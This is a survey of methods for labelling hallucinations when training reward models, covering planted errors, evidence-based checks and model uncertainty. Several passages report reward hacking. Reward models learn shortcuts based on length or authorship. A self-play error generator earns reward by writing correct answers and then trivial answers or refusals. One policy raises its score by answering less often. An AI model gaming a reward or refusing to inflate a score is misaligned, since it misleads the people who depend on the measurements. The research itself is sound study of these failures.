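*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a reward model four answers to a prompt, only one of them correct, and counts how often the correct answer gets the highest score. For the part on factuality, the team collected some wrong answers that models gave without being told to make errors, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted all the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of questions where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which of the four answers was the most accurate.

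The test was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural, which Malik and colleagues take to mean that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. They don't report the scores that would show the size of the gap. They found no clear difference when all four answers came from the same model. The final test mixes 213 natural cases with 269 induced ones, partly because there were too few natural cases to use alone.

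This finding is about evaluation, and the reward models involved had mostly been trained on other kinds of data. It shows that a model instructed to make mistakes produces ones that are easier to notice than its usual mistakes. They may be cruder, or the instruction may change the style of the whole answer. The second possibility is more worrying for training, because a reward model can then lower its loss by recognizing the style, without learning anything about facts.

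### What the loss rewards

Li, Fan and colleagues work out what a reward model learns from planted pairs in the ideal case. Take two possible outputs, a and b. Let P(a) be the frequency of a among the chosen outputs and Q(a) its frequency among the rejected ones, and likewise for b. If training compares chosen and rejected outputs at random, a beats b in proportion to P(a)Q(b), and b beats a in proportion to P(b)Q(a). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a winning equals the actual one:

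σ(β(s(a) − s(b))) = P(a)Q(b) / (P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a)).

Here s is the score and β is a constant that scales it. Solving for the gap gives

β(s(a) − s(b)) = log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b)),

and one scoring rule satisfies this for every pair at once:

s(y) = (1/β) log(p(y) / q(y)) + C.

In this formula, p(y) is the probability of output y among the originals for a given image and prompt, q(y) is its probability among the planted versions, and C is any constant. The score measures how much more typical an output is of the originals than of the planted versions. With β = 1, a caption four times as common among the originals as among the planted versions scores log 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than one equally common in both.

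The formula measures how much an output resembles a planted one, not whether it is true or how wrong it is. If the planted versions are shorter, blander or written by a different author, the ideal score reflects that difference as well as the false detail.

The result assumes that a reward model can assign any score to any output, but a real one only approximates the ideal score. The result also covers only comparisons between a chosen output and a rejected one from a different example. These made up seven eighths of the comparisons in the team's training, and the rest compared each original with its own edited copy.

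### One-word edits to captions

Given the formula, one remedy is to create the planted version by changing only one fact in the original. Li, Fan and colleagues start with captions from the web and change a colour, number, size or position. In one example, the fence next to a pair of horses changes from red to blue. The author, style and length stay the same. About two thirds of their pairs are made this way. In the others, the caption ends with a piece of another caption, has its sentences shuffled, or belongs to a different image.

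Their reward model is unusually small. It passes the image and caption through Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images. It then averages the internal values from a middle layer over the caption's tokens and multiplies the averages by a list of weights. Only these weights are trained, and the smallest version of Qwen3-VL has 2,048 of them. The team used labelled data only to choose the layer.

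A simplified model shows why a reward model learns more from edits to the same caption than from captions of other images. Suppose that a share η of the original captions is correct and that an edit always turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse. Captions from other images are correct equally often, so correctness doesn't help distinguish them from the originals, and the reward model learns only whether a caption matches the topic. With edited copies, the ideal score gap between the correct and incorrect versions is log(η / (1 − η)). At η = 0.9 the gap is 2.2 points, so the reward model learns the right order even though 10% of its labels are backwards.

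Experiments support this. When the team trained the whole reward model only on captions from other images, it reached 99% accuracy on such pairs but did worse than an untrained reward model on a preference benchmark. It had learned a shortcut based on length and style.

To test the effect of authorship, the team trained a reward model on pairs in which a person wrote the chosen caption and the policy wrote the rejected one. The reward model learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing. On the same benchmark, where models wrote both responses in each pair, it scored the better response higher only 36% of the time, well below chance. Selecting the top-scored of 16 policy captions for each image produced a hallucinated object more often than selecting one at random. Accuracy on the benchmark rose to 69% when the training pairs instead used the policy's own caption as the chosen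 response and an edited copy of it as the rejected one.

### Edited pairs against curated ones

Li, Fan and colleagues compared their data with RLAIF-V, a curated dataset of preference pairs that other researchers built with AI feedback. They trained the small reward model on 15,000 pairs from each source.

| Training pairs | Preference benchmark | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, hallucination only |
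|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | 57.4% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| Mixed edits | 58.4% | 67.9% | 76.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 54.4% | 66.0% | 73.7% |

The first column covers the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the team considers informative, and VL-RewardBench is another test of reward models for images. Training on the planted pairs gives accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than training on the curated pairs, including on hallucination, which RLAIF-V was designed to reduce. Two things weaken the comparison. The web captions are more than twice as long, so the planted pairs contain 6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.6 million in the curated pairs. Also, when the team trained the whole model on the curated pairs, instead of only the 2,048 weights, accuracy in the first column rose to 61.3%, higher than with either kind of planted pair.

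With the largest Qwen3-VL model, the method scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o's published result. GPT-4o is now an old baseline, and a better comparison is the same Qwen3-VL model prompted as a judge. On the one benchmark where the team tested this, the prompted model scored 64.6% and the trained weights scored 59.9%.

Even with small edits, the rejected captions still differ from the originals in length. Shuffled and spliced captions are shorter than their originals, which makes the rejected captions about 5% shorter overall. On a part of Multimodal RewardBench where length matters, the reward model based on the smallest version of Qwen3-VL scored 99.8%, while one based on a larger version scored 18.7%. The smaller model gave lower scores to longer text and the larger model gave higher ones, although both were trained on the same kinds of edits.

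### The same benchmark score from different errors

The choice of planted errors can change what a reward model judges well, even when its score on a benchmark barely changes. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked their edited captions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one reward model on the quarter of edits that lowered the match most and another on the quarter that lowered it least. The two scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench, the first was better at judging hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%), while the second was better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

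The split is imperfect because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption and many of the edits came later, so CLIP missed some edits because of their position rather than their subtlety. Even so, two developers could plant errors in the same captions, get the same benchmark score and end up with different reward models.

### Planted errors and the policy's own mistakes

Li, Fan and colleagues also tested the main objection, that the reward models might only be recognising edits. They took real captions that the policy had written and made edited copies, each with one false detail. Every reward model ranked the original above its false copy at least 93% of the time. When the edits kept the caption true, the preference for the original disappeared. The smallest reward model chose the original 51% of the time and a larger one only 29%. By contrast, a method that picks the text with the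 highest probability under the language model chose the original 91% of the time. The reward models had therefore learned something about false details, not just how to spot an edit.

It was still not enough to choose well among natural captions. The team measured this with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image, and reported the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Across four combinations of model and prompt, that share averaged 37.1% for the policy's single most likely caption. Choosing the best of 16 captions with one of the reward models trained on edits gave 39.7%, which is slightly worse. A perfect choice would have given 7.7%, so most sets of 16 included a caption with no absent objects. Telling a caption from a damaged copy of itself was much easier than finding the most truthful of 16 captions that differed throughout.

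The team then replaced the planted errors with the policy's own errors. An automatic check marked the policy's answers and captions as right or wrong, and the reward model trained on 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong output for the same prompt. The captions it selected had a CHAIR rate of 32.1%, 5.1 points below the rate for the policy's most likely captions (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When the team left one of the two caption prompts out of training, the rate on that prompt still fell by 4.1 points.

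CHAIR was used both to label the captions and to measure the result, so the result shows only that the captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are more accurate in general. Natural errors led to better captions than planted errors did, but they made the reward model worse at judging other models' outputs, and its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

### Errors that fool some of the judges

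If natural errors are harder to detect than planted ones, better planting might reduce the difference. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) try this in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* with code completion, where a model fills a gap in a file while a programmer types. The correct completion is what the developer wrote. Three OpenAI models write the incorrect ones, one for each of four types of hallucination: a method that does not exist, an invented parameter, an undefined variable and a fictitious import. This produced 2.5 million pairs from about 400,000 gaps without anyone having to run the code.

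The "fool rate" measures how convincing a planted error is. Three smaller models judge the completion without being told that it may be wrong, and the fool rate is the share of them that accept it as correct (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). Erfanian and colleagues report that harder errors are more useful for training, and that the largest gain per example comes from errors that only some of the models accept. An error that none of them accept adds little to training, while one that they all accept may be too subtle to learn from, or may not be an error at all, since an "invented" method sometimes turns out to exist.

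The study does not train a reward model, and its main experiment does not train on planted errors. That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on the developers' own code, which raised the share of exactly correct completions from 42.9% to 61.7% on a test of hallucinations in code. It also did not use the fool rate, which serves to select which gaps to train on. Two further experiments trained on the pairs. ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen output with a penalty on the rejected one, reached 62.4%, 0.7 points more than imitation alone. DPO fell to 24.2%, far below the untrained model, partly because the model no longer stopped at the end of the gap.

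### A generator that adapts to the detector

An error that fools half the judges today may fool none of them after training. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, therefore train the model that plants the errors along with the one that detects them. Both start from the same base model. The detector first learns from examples labelled by people, so the method doesn't do without human work entirely. It then tries ten times to recognise each hallucinated answer that the generator writes, and the generator's reward is

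- 0 if the detector never succeeds, and
- 1 minus its success rate otherwise.

The generator earns 0.7 if the detector succeeds three times out of ten, and nothing if the detector succeeds every time. The generator also earns nothing if the detector fails every time, which is meant to discourage errors that the detector has no chance of learning from.

With this reward alone, the generator learned to write correct answers. The detector rightly classified most of them as free of hallucinations, so the generator received a high reward, and every such answer entered the training data wrongly labeled as a hallucination. Yang and colleagues then restricted the reward to answers that either lack the known correct answer to the question or name a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the source documents. The generator began to write trivial answers or refuse to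 answer, which also lack the correct answer without containing anything false, so Yang and colleagues penalized those responses by a full point.

When the team removed the first two checks, the generator's average reward rose to 1.0, but none of the ten answers they read by hand contained a hallucination. With all the checks in place, nine out of ten did. Ten answers is a tiny sample, but the difference is large enough to show that the checks mattered.

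The team compared an adaptive generator with a fixed one to see whether adaptation helps. The scores are averages over 11 hallucination detection datasets.

| Generator | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the detector | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Never changes | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The two were nearly equal in the first round. In the second, the detector that kept training on the same generator's errors lost almost ten points and finished well below its starting score. This roughly fits the main objection. The detector first learns something general from a fixed source of planted errors, and further training on that source then makes it worse at recognising errors from other sources. The gain from adapting is small by comparison, at 1.9 points over two rounds, and a detector trained with help from a stronger model still scored higher, at 86.4.

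### When planting gives a good label

A planted error gives a reliable label when the original is right, the edit is certain to change a fact, and the two versions are otherwise alike. Changing 1932 to 1934 in answer A meets all three conditions, because the source text gives the year. If the original already had the year wrong, the edit could put the correct year into the rejected version. Adding a detail is riskier than replacing one, because a detail the source doesn't support may still be true. A model asked to add such a detail to answer A might write that the main span is steel, as in answer D. The label "hallucinated" would then be correct under reference faithfulness but wrong under factual correctness.

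Planted errors also provide no ranking between A and the vague answer C, because every rejected output contains a falsehood. Without the penalty for trivial answers, the self-play generator would easily mislabel vague answers as hallucinations. If the known answer is "1932", for example, a reply that the bridge opened in the 1930s would count as a hallucination because it doesn't contain "1932". Ranking A above C requires planting vagueness instead of falsehood, as Shen and colleagues do in RMBoost when they ask a model for a deliberately weaker answer.

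Planted errors are still weakest for teaching a reward model to choose among a policy's ordinary outputs, where natural errors worked better in the caption experiments. They can still be useful as a first stage of training when natural errors are scarce. With a mid-sized version of Qwen3-VL and only 2,400 pairs from the policy's own outputs, a reward model that had first trained on edited captions scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, while one that skipped that stage scored 61.6%. With the smallest version and 3,462 pairs, training on edited captions first made almost no difference.

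## Checking outputs against evidence or known answers

Mistakes in a policy's ordinary outputs don't come already labeled, as planted errors do. On the third view of where labels should come from, a judge's opinion isn't enough to find these mistakes, and a label deserves trust only when something outside the judge supports it.

The main argument for this view is that the policy and the judge may lack the same facts. Both learn from similar text, so the policy is likely to get a rarely mentioned fact wrong and the judge is likely to miss the mistake. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, suspect that the judge's labels involve a kind of circular reasoning. In their examples, GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong ZIP code for the town of Ronkonkoma and an invented name for Ella Fitzgerald's mother.

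*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measured how much evidence helps a model check claims. People who checked InstructGPT's biographies against Wikipedia found support for 42.5% of the claims. ChatGPT labeled 82.1% of them as supported when it had no evidence, and 47.6% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. A current model would recall more facts, but probably still the fewest about the obscure people whose biographies contain the most errors.

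Outside evidence also changes what the label means. Min and colleagues check only whether a source that users trust supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. This is reference faithfulness with an encyclopedia as the reference. Answer D about the bridge would pass this check if the encyclopedia mentions the steel span.

### From an output to a score

Most systems that check long outputs follow the same five steps.

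1. A language model splits the output into claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a label for the whole sentence would lose a lot.
2. The system makes each claim self-contained. "It carries a tram line" has to name the bridge, or the search will return nothing useful.
3. The system retrieves evidence for the claim from a fixed collection or a search engine.
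4. A model reads the claim with the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. The system combines the verdicts into a score for the output, usually starting from precision, the share of claims with support.

Answer B makes four claims: the bridge opened in 1932, it carries a road, it carries a railway, and it carries a tram line. The evidence supports the first three, so the answer's precision is 0.75. Answer A makes only those three claims, so its precision is 1.

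The best-known methods for checking outputs against evidence are FActScore, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) and VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024).

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | Every piece of information | Every piece of information, then drops those it considers irrelevant | Only claims that a source could confirm or refute |
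| How it handles "he" and "it" | Leaves them in | Rewrites each claim in a separate step | Reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction |
| Where it looks | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Precision | Precision combined with the number of supported claims | Same as SAFE |

FActScore was designed for biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt for other subjects, and Song and colleagues found that this produces claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE can also count one fact several times, for example by extracting both that a house is a museum and that it is one of the best museums of its kind. Its relevance check is meant to remove useless claims, but it also removes some checkable ones.

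VeriScore extracts a claim only if it describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. However, the raters had to pick the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimize. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

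### What "unsupported" covers

Song and colleagues also had people compare 320 claims with the search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only nine. They were inconclusive for the other 135, usually because they left out part of the claim or didn't confirm how its parts were connected. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one that referred to "a systematic review" without saying which.

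Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore groups them with inconclusive claims in one "unsupported" category. This is reasonable for comparing models, but "unsupported" makes a poor hallucination label. In this sample, 94% of the claims in that category were inconclusive. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to penalize claims that are hard to look up, whether or not they are false.

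### How the score decides the preference

A developer who turns scores into preference pairs has to choose how to combine the verdicts on individual claims, and that choice can reverse which answer is preferred. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them supported, and another makes sixteen, twelve of them supported. Ranking by precision puts the first answer ahead, at 0.90 against 0.75, while ranking by the number of supported claims puts the second ahead, at 12 against 9.

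SAFE and VeriScore use a compromise called F1@K. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Then

precision P = S / T, recall R = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of 0 when S = 0. At K = 9, the first answer scores 0.95 and the second 0.86. At K = 12, the first drops to 0.82 and the second stays at 0.86. The two tie at K = 11, so a small change in K can reverse the label.

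The K in F1@K has no natural value. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models make in a given subject area, so adding a model that makes many claims can reverse a preference between two unchanged answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Reported scores also vary with K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on SAFE's benchmark, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0, but its score fell to 66.4 at K = 178.

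F1@K scores the vague answer C lower than A, which precision alone can't do. C makes two supported claims and A makes three, so at K = 3 C scores 0.8 and A scores 1. But C scores lower because it makes fewer claims, not because they are vague, so a third vague but supported claim would raise its score to 1.

### Preference pairs from Wikipedia checks

FactTune appears to be the first full use of such scores to build preference pairs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They trained it without human labels on two tasks, writing short biographies and answering medical questions. Llama-1-7B wrote ten biographies of each of the 296 people in the training set, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.

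GPT-3.5 split every response into claims, and a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared each claim with Wikipedia. The team paired the responses in every possible way, labeled the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten biographies give 45 pairs per person, or up to 13,320 pairs in total, and the medical answers give up to 13,500. The team trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, so the method needs Wikipedia only during training. A second version of FactTune replaces Wikipedia with the model's own confidence.

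The table shows the average number of claims per response for Llama-2-7B on people and conditions outside the training set.

| Policy | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

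The policy made more correct claims than the fine-tuned baseline on both tasks, although labels based on precision could have taught it to say less. However, GPT-4 rated most of the sampled responses as less conversational than the baseline's.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training data and to produce the results in the table, so they also paid people to check responses from the Llama-1 versions against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The gain measured by FActScore was about the same on biographies but larger on medical questions, at 27 points compared with the checkers' 18.

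*FLAME* (2024) builds its pairs in the same way, using FActScore to rank the two biographies in each of the 45 possible pairs from a set of ten. The chosen response in such a pair may still contain false claims, and DPO raises their probability along with the rest. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labeling each sentence as correct or incorrect, so that the policy learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

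### Turning verdicts into token rewards

A system can also use the verdicts directly as rewards, without forming pairs. RLFH, the method in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), does this. The policy writes a response, splits it into sentences and then into statements, and compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels each statement correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It then rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.

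The reward for truthfulness is

r_truth = α f(verdict) |g(informativeness)|,

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, g converts the rating into a weight, and α sets how much truthfulness counts overall. As an illustration, let f be +1 or −1, let g be the rating itself, and let α = 1. A correct opening year with a rating of 4 earns 4 points, and an invented tram line with a rating of 2 costs 2 points.

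Each sentence also earns

r_info = β log(μ + max(ε, Σ g)),

where the sum covers its statements, β is another weight, and μ and ε set a minimum. This is meant to stop the policy from refusing or giving very short answers. The logarithm limits the benefit of adding more. With β = μ = 1, a sentence with a total rating of 3 earns 1.4 points, and one with a total of 7 earns 2.1.

RLFH then matches each statement to the words in the response and places the statement's reward on its last token. Reinforcement learning can therefore penalize the statement about the tram line without penalizing the one about the opening year. To test whether separate rewards for each statement help, Wen and colleagues also tried one reward per sentence and one per response. The scores are FActScores averaged over three sets of questions.

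| Policy | Before training | One reward per response | One per sentence | One per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

Some of the improvement comes from the policy answering less often, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. The Qwen policy responded to 73% of the biography prompts before training and 59% after.

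The policy judges its own outputs, but it only has to compare a statement with a passage, not recall the fact. Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge instead made no difference for Qwen and slightly lowered the score for Llama, from 0.686 to 0.675. Wen and colleagues still warn that a model could make errors and then approve them in ways that people would find hard to notice.

### Reusing claims that people have already checked

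Retrieval can be avoided altogether when the evidence work is already done. Fact-checking datasets contain claims that people have labelled true or false, and Cao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoHall*, use them to label new text from any model:

1. The model receives a claim, without its label, and writes a "reference" for it, meaning a summary of a source that bears on the claim.
2. A language model reads the claim and the reference and decides whether the claim is true.
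3. If that verdict differs from the dataset's label, the reference gets the label "hallucination".

For example, one dataset contains the true claim that the sun has cooled slightly during the last 35 years of global warming. ChatGPT wrote a reference in which NASA reports that the sun's energy has been increasing. That reference led to a verdict of "false" on a true claim, so it counts as a hallucination. Cao and colleagues used about 900 to 1,000 claims from each of three datasets and labelled 16% to 23% of GPT-4o's references as hallucinations. In a sample of 100 verdicts, people agreed with 92, and most of the errors were hallucinations that the method missed.

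That check tests only the verdict in the second step and does not establish whether the reference is real. If the model invents a NASA report that supports a true claim, the verdict matches the dataset and the invented report passes as factual.

The dataset's own labels can cause the opposite error. WICE, one of the three datasets, pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the articles they cite, and labels a sentence "not supported" if the cited article doesn't back it. AutoHall treats those sentences as false, although some may be true. This may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in less than 3% of its references for the climate and health datasets but in 31% to 34% for WICE. Cao and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that the model saw the climate and health datasets during training.

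### Counting words instead of reading evidence

Checking every sentence during reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a short run with 100 updates, three questions per update, 16 responses per question and five sentences per response requires 24,000 checks. Their method, CorVer, uses word counts instead of a judge. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and CorVer uses an index of Wikipedia to count how often the subject's words appear near the object's.

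The team checked 700 sentences by hand to test whether this count of joint appearances is related to truth. Of the sentences whose subject and object never appeared together, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object appeared together at least 20 times. The team sampled separately from each range of counts, so these figures describe accuracy within those ranges, not a model's overall accuracy.

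The reward for a sentence is −0.2 when the count is zero, −0.1 for counts from 1 to 4, 0 for counts from 5 to 19, and +0.1 for counts of 20 or more. These amounts are small because the signal is unreliable. A response also gains 2 points if its final answer matches the known one and loses 1 point otherwise, so the reward for a familiar-sounding falsehood can't offset the penalty for a wrong answer.

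The count can detect an invented name but miss a wrong game or date, as one response about the Philadelphia Flyers shows. The response included a made-up governor of Pennsylvania, "Philipp Mehldau", whose name never appears near the state's, and that sentence received −0.2. According to another sentence, the team beat the Buffalo Sabres in game 5 on May 19, 1975. The deciding game was game 6, on May 27, but the two teams' names appear together 16,484 times, so the sentence received +0.1. The count also doesn't depend on the relation between subject and object, so it would be the same for a sentence in which the Sabres beat the Flyers.

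Even so, the reward was useful in training. The team averaged results for two Qwen3 models over five sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

| Source of the sentence rewards | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CorVer, word counts | 35.5% | 1 h 49 min |
| FSPO, a model that compares sentences with evidence | 32.0% | 10 h 1 min |
| RLFH, a language model as judge | 28.8% | 18 h 53 min |

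The comparison disadvantages RLFH, which was designed for long, informative responses. A more controlled test removed only the word counts from CorVer and kept the reward for correct answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Adding the relation to the search, which should have made the check stricter, also lowered accuracy, to 61.3%.

### When a known answer labels the steps

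In mathematics, the outside evidence is usually the correct final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses that answer to label individual steps. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a language model finish it several times from there, and counts how many of the continuations reach the known answer.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from a step are correct. The soft label for the step is the share that are correct, 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 because at least one continuation is correct. Repeating this after each step labels the entire solution without anyone reading it.

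Training with these step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

The label measures how likely the model is to succeed from this point, so an incorrect step can still get a good label. A model may write 2 × 5 × 7 = 74, notice the mistake in the next line and finish correctly. It may also make a second mistake that cancels the first, or guess the answer. On hard problems, a correct step can get a bad label because every continuation from it fails.

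The hard label can often be wrong. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that each of the eight continuations has only a 10% chance of success. There is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight fail and the hard label marks the correct step as wrong. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the hard label marks the wrong step as correct. Both steps are equally likely to be marked correct because the method uses only the success rate. A stronger model would also succeed more often from the same step, so the label depends partly on which model writes the continuations.

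Alibaba's Qwen team examined this noise in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained separate process reward models on labels from continuations, a language model judge, and people. The model trained on human labels was the best at locating errors in solutions, and the one trained on labels from continuations was the worst, although it had the most training data.

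The team then kept only the solutions for which two automatic sources, the continuations and the judge, gave the same location for the first error. This left about 40% of the data. Reward models trained on this smaller set did better than those trained on all the labels from continuations. Agreement between the two sources is informative because they tend to fail for different reasons.

The study also found that the usual test of process reward models can hide the problem. Best-of-N tests check only the final answer, so a reward model can do well on them even if it gives high scores to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Many reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they had learned to score the answer more than the steps leading to it.

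### Missing evidence, uncheckable claims and cost

When checking facts, the most common problem is missing evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported in biographies by Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked unsupported only because the page didn't mention them, as it presumably would have if they were true. An actor's role in a film is one example. Three were the checkers' own errors, including a claim that a man had worked for a newspaper, which appeared on the newspaper's page but not on his. Wikipedia was wrong about one other claim.

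The choice of source therefore affects the labels. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a search of Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims per response correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82. Hallucination labels depend on the unsupported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five training methods and found that the evidence source, the value of K and the judge each changed the scores more than any of the methods did. They add that true claims unrelated to the prompt also raise these scores.

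Much of what people ask language models to write contains little to check. Song and colleagues found 2.3 checkable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories. The pipeline extracts no claims from advice or opinions, so it can't label them. Arguments are also hard to check. For example, the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones can't be split into smaller facts without losing its point, and a search for the whole sentence may not find a page that confirms it.

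Errors by the checker matter more for training than for evaluation. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two points of the human score for each of the three systems tested, but these scores are averages over many biographies, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, yet its averages for two of the systems were further from the human scores because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. A preference pair contains only two responses, so mistakes are much less likely to cancel out. If one biography has 18 of 20 claims supported and another has 17, one wrong verdict can make them tie and two can reverse the label.

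Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Automatic checking is much cheaper, but it still requires several model calls for every claim. Song and colleagues calculated that SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when run one at a time, and that the instructions alone cost $1.70. Prices have fallen a lot since 2024, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) adapts VeriScore to run faster.

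## Reading the label from the model's own uncertainty

Some researchers think developers can label a model's answers without outside evidence, which is costly and incomplete, because the model's own uncertainty often indicates its errors. If a model has seen a fact in many texts, it should give the same answer each time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Tian and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a language model's confidence in an answer is closely related to the chance that the answer is right. Labels based on this confidence need no reference text, so they can cover niche subjects that encyclopedias treat badly, and producing them takes only the computing time to run the model.

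Developers measure the model's confidence either by sampling several answers and comparing them, or by reading the values it computes internally as it writes.

### Measuring disagreement between sampled answers

The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model might well give a different one next time. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

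H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. Two answers usually belong to the same group if each one implies the other, and a second model makes that decision. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" go together. "1932" and "the 1930s" do not, because the decade doesn't imply the year.

Suppose a model says ten times when the bridge opened, and answers 1932 five times, 1934 three times and 1936 twice. Then

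H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03.

H would be 0 for ten matching answers and log 10, or 2.30, for ten different ones. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides H by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives a score from 0 to 1. This example scores 0.45. A developer can then choose a threshold and label everything above it as a hallucination.

Semantic entropy works better for short answers than for long ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) tested it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item (0.5 is guessing). Its AUC on trivia questions was 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.72 and 0.71 for names, dates and similar details in long answers. To score such a detail, the researchers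 cut the answer off just before it and sampled ten continuations, which may differ simply because several true statements could come next.

### Preference pairs from the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues use the same idea in the version of FactTune that doesn't need Wikipedia. It extracts claims and pairs responses as the Wikipedia version does, but the scores come from the model's own answers:

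1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question.
2. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times.
3. A program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
4. The share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score.
5. The response's score is the average over its claims.

The questions need careful wording. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between "cello" and "basketball" even if the model knows which instrument he plays.

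The score depends more on the question than on the claim. If half of the sampled answers are 1932, the claim scores 0.5 whether the response gave the year as 1932 or 1936. The labels therefore penalize a response for raising a point the model is unsure about, even if the response gets it right.

They also favour vague answers. Suppose the model is certain that the bridge carries road and rail. Answer A then scores (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. All the sampled years fall in the 1930s, so answer C, which gives only the decade, scores 1 and becomes the chosen response.

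The table shows the share of claims that were correct after training.

| Policy | Llama-1, biographies | Llama-1, medical | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 63.0% | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| FactTune with model confidence | 78.3% | 64.2% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
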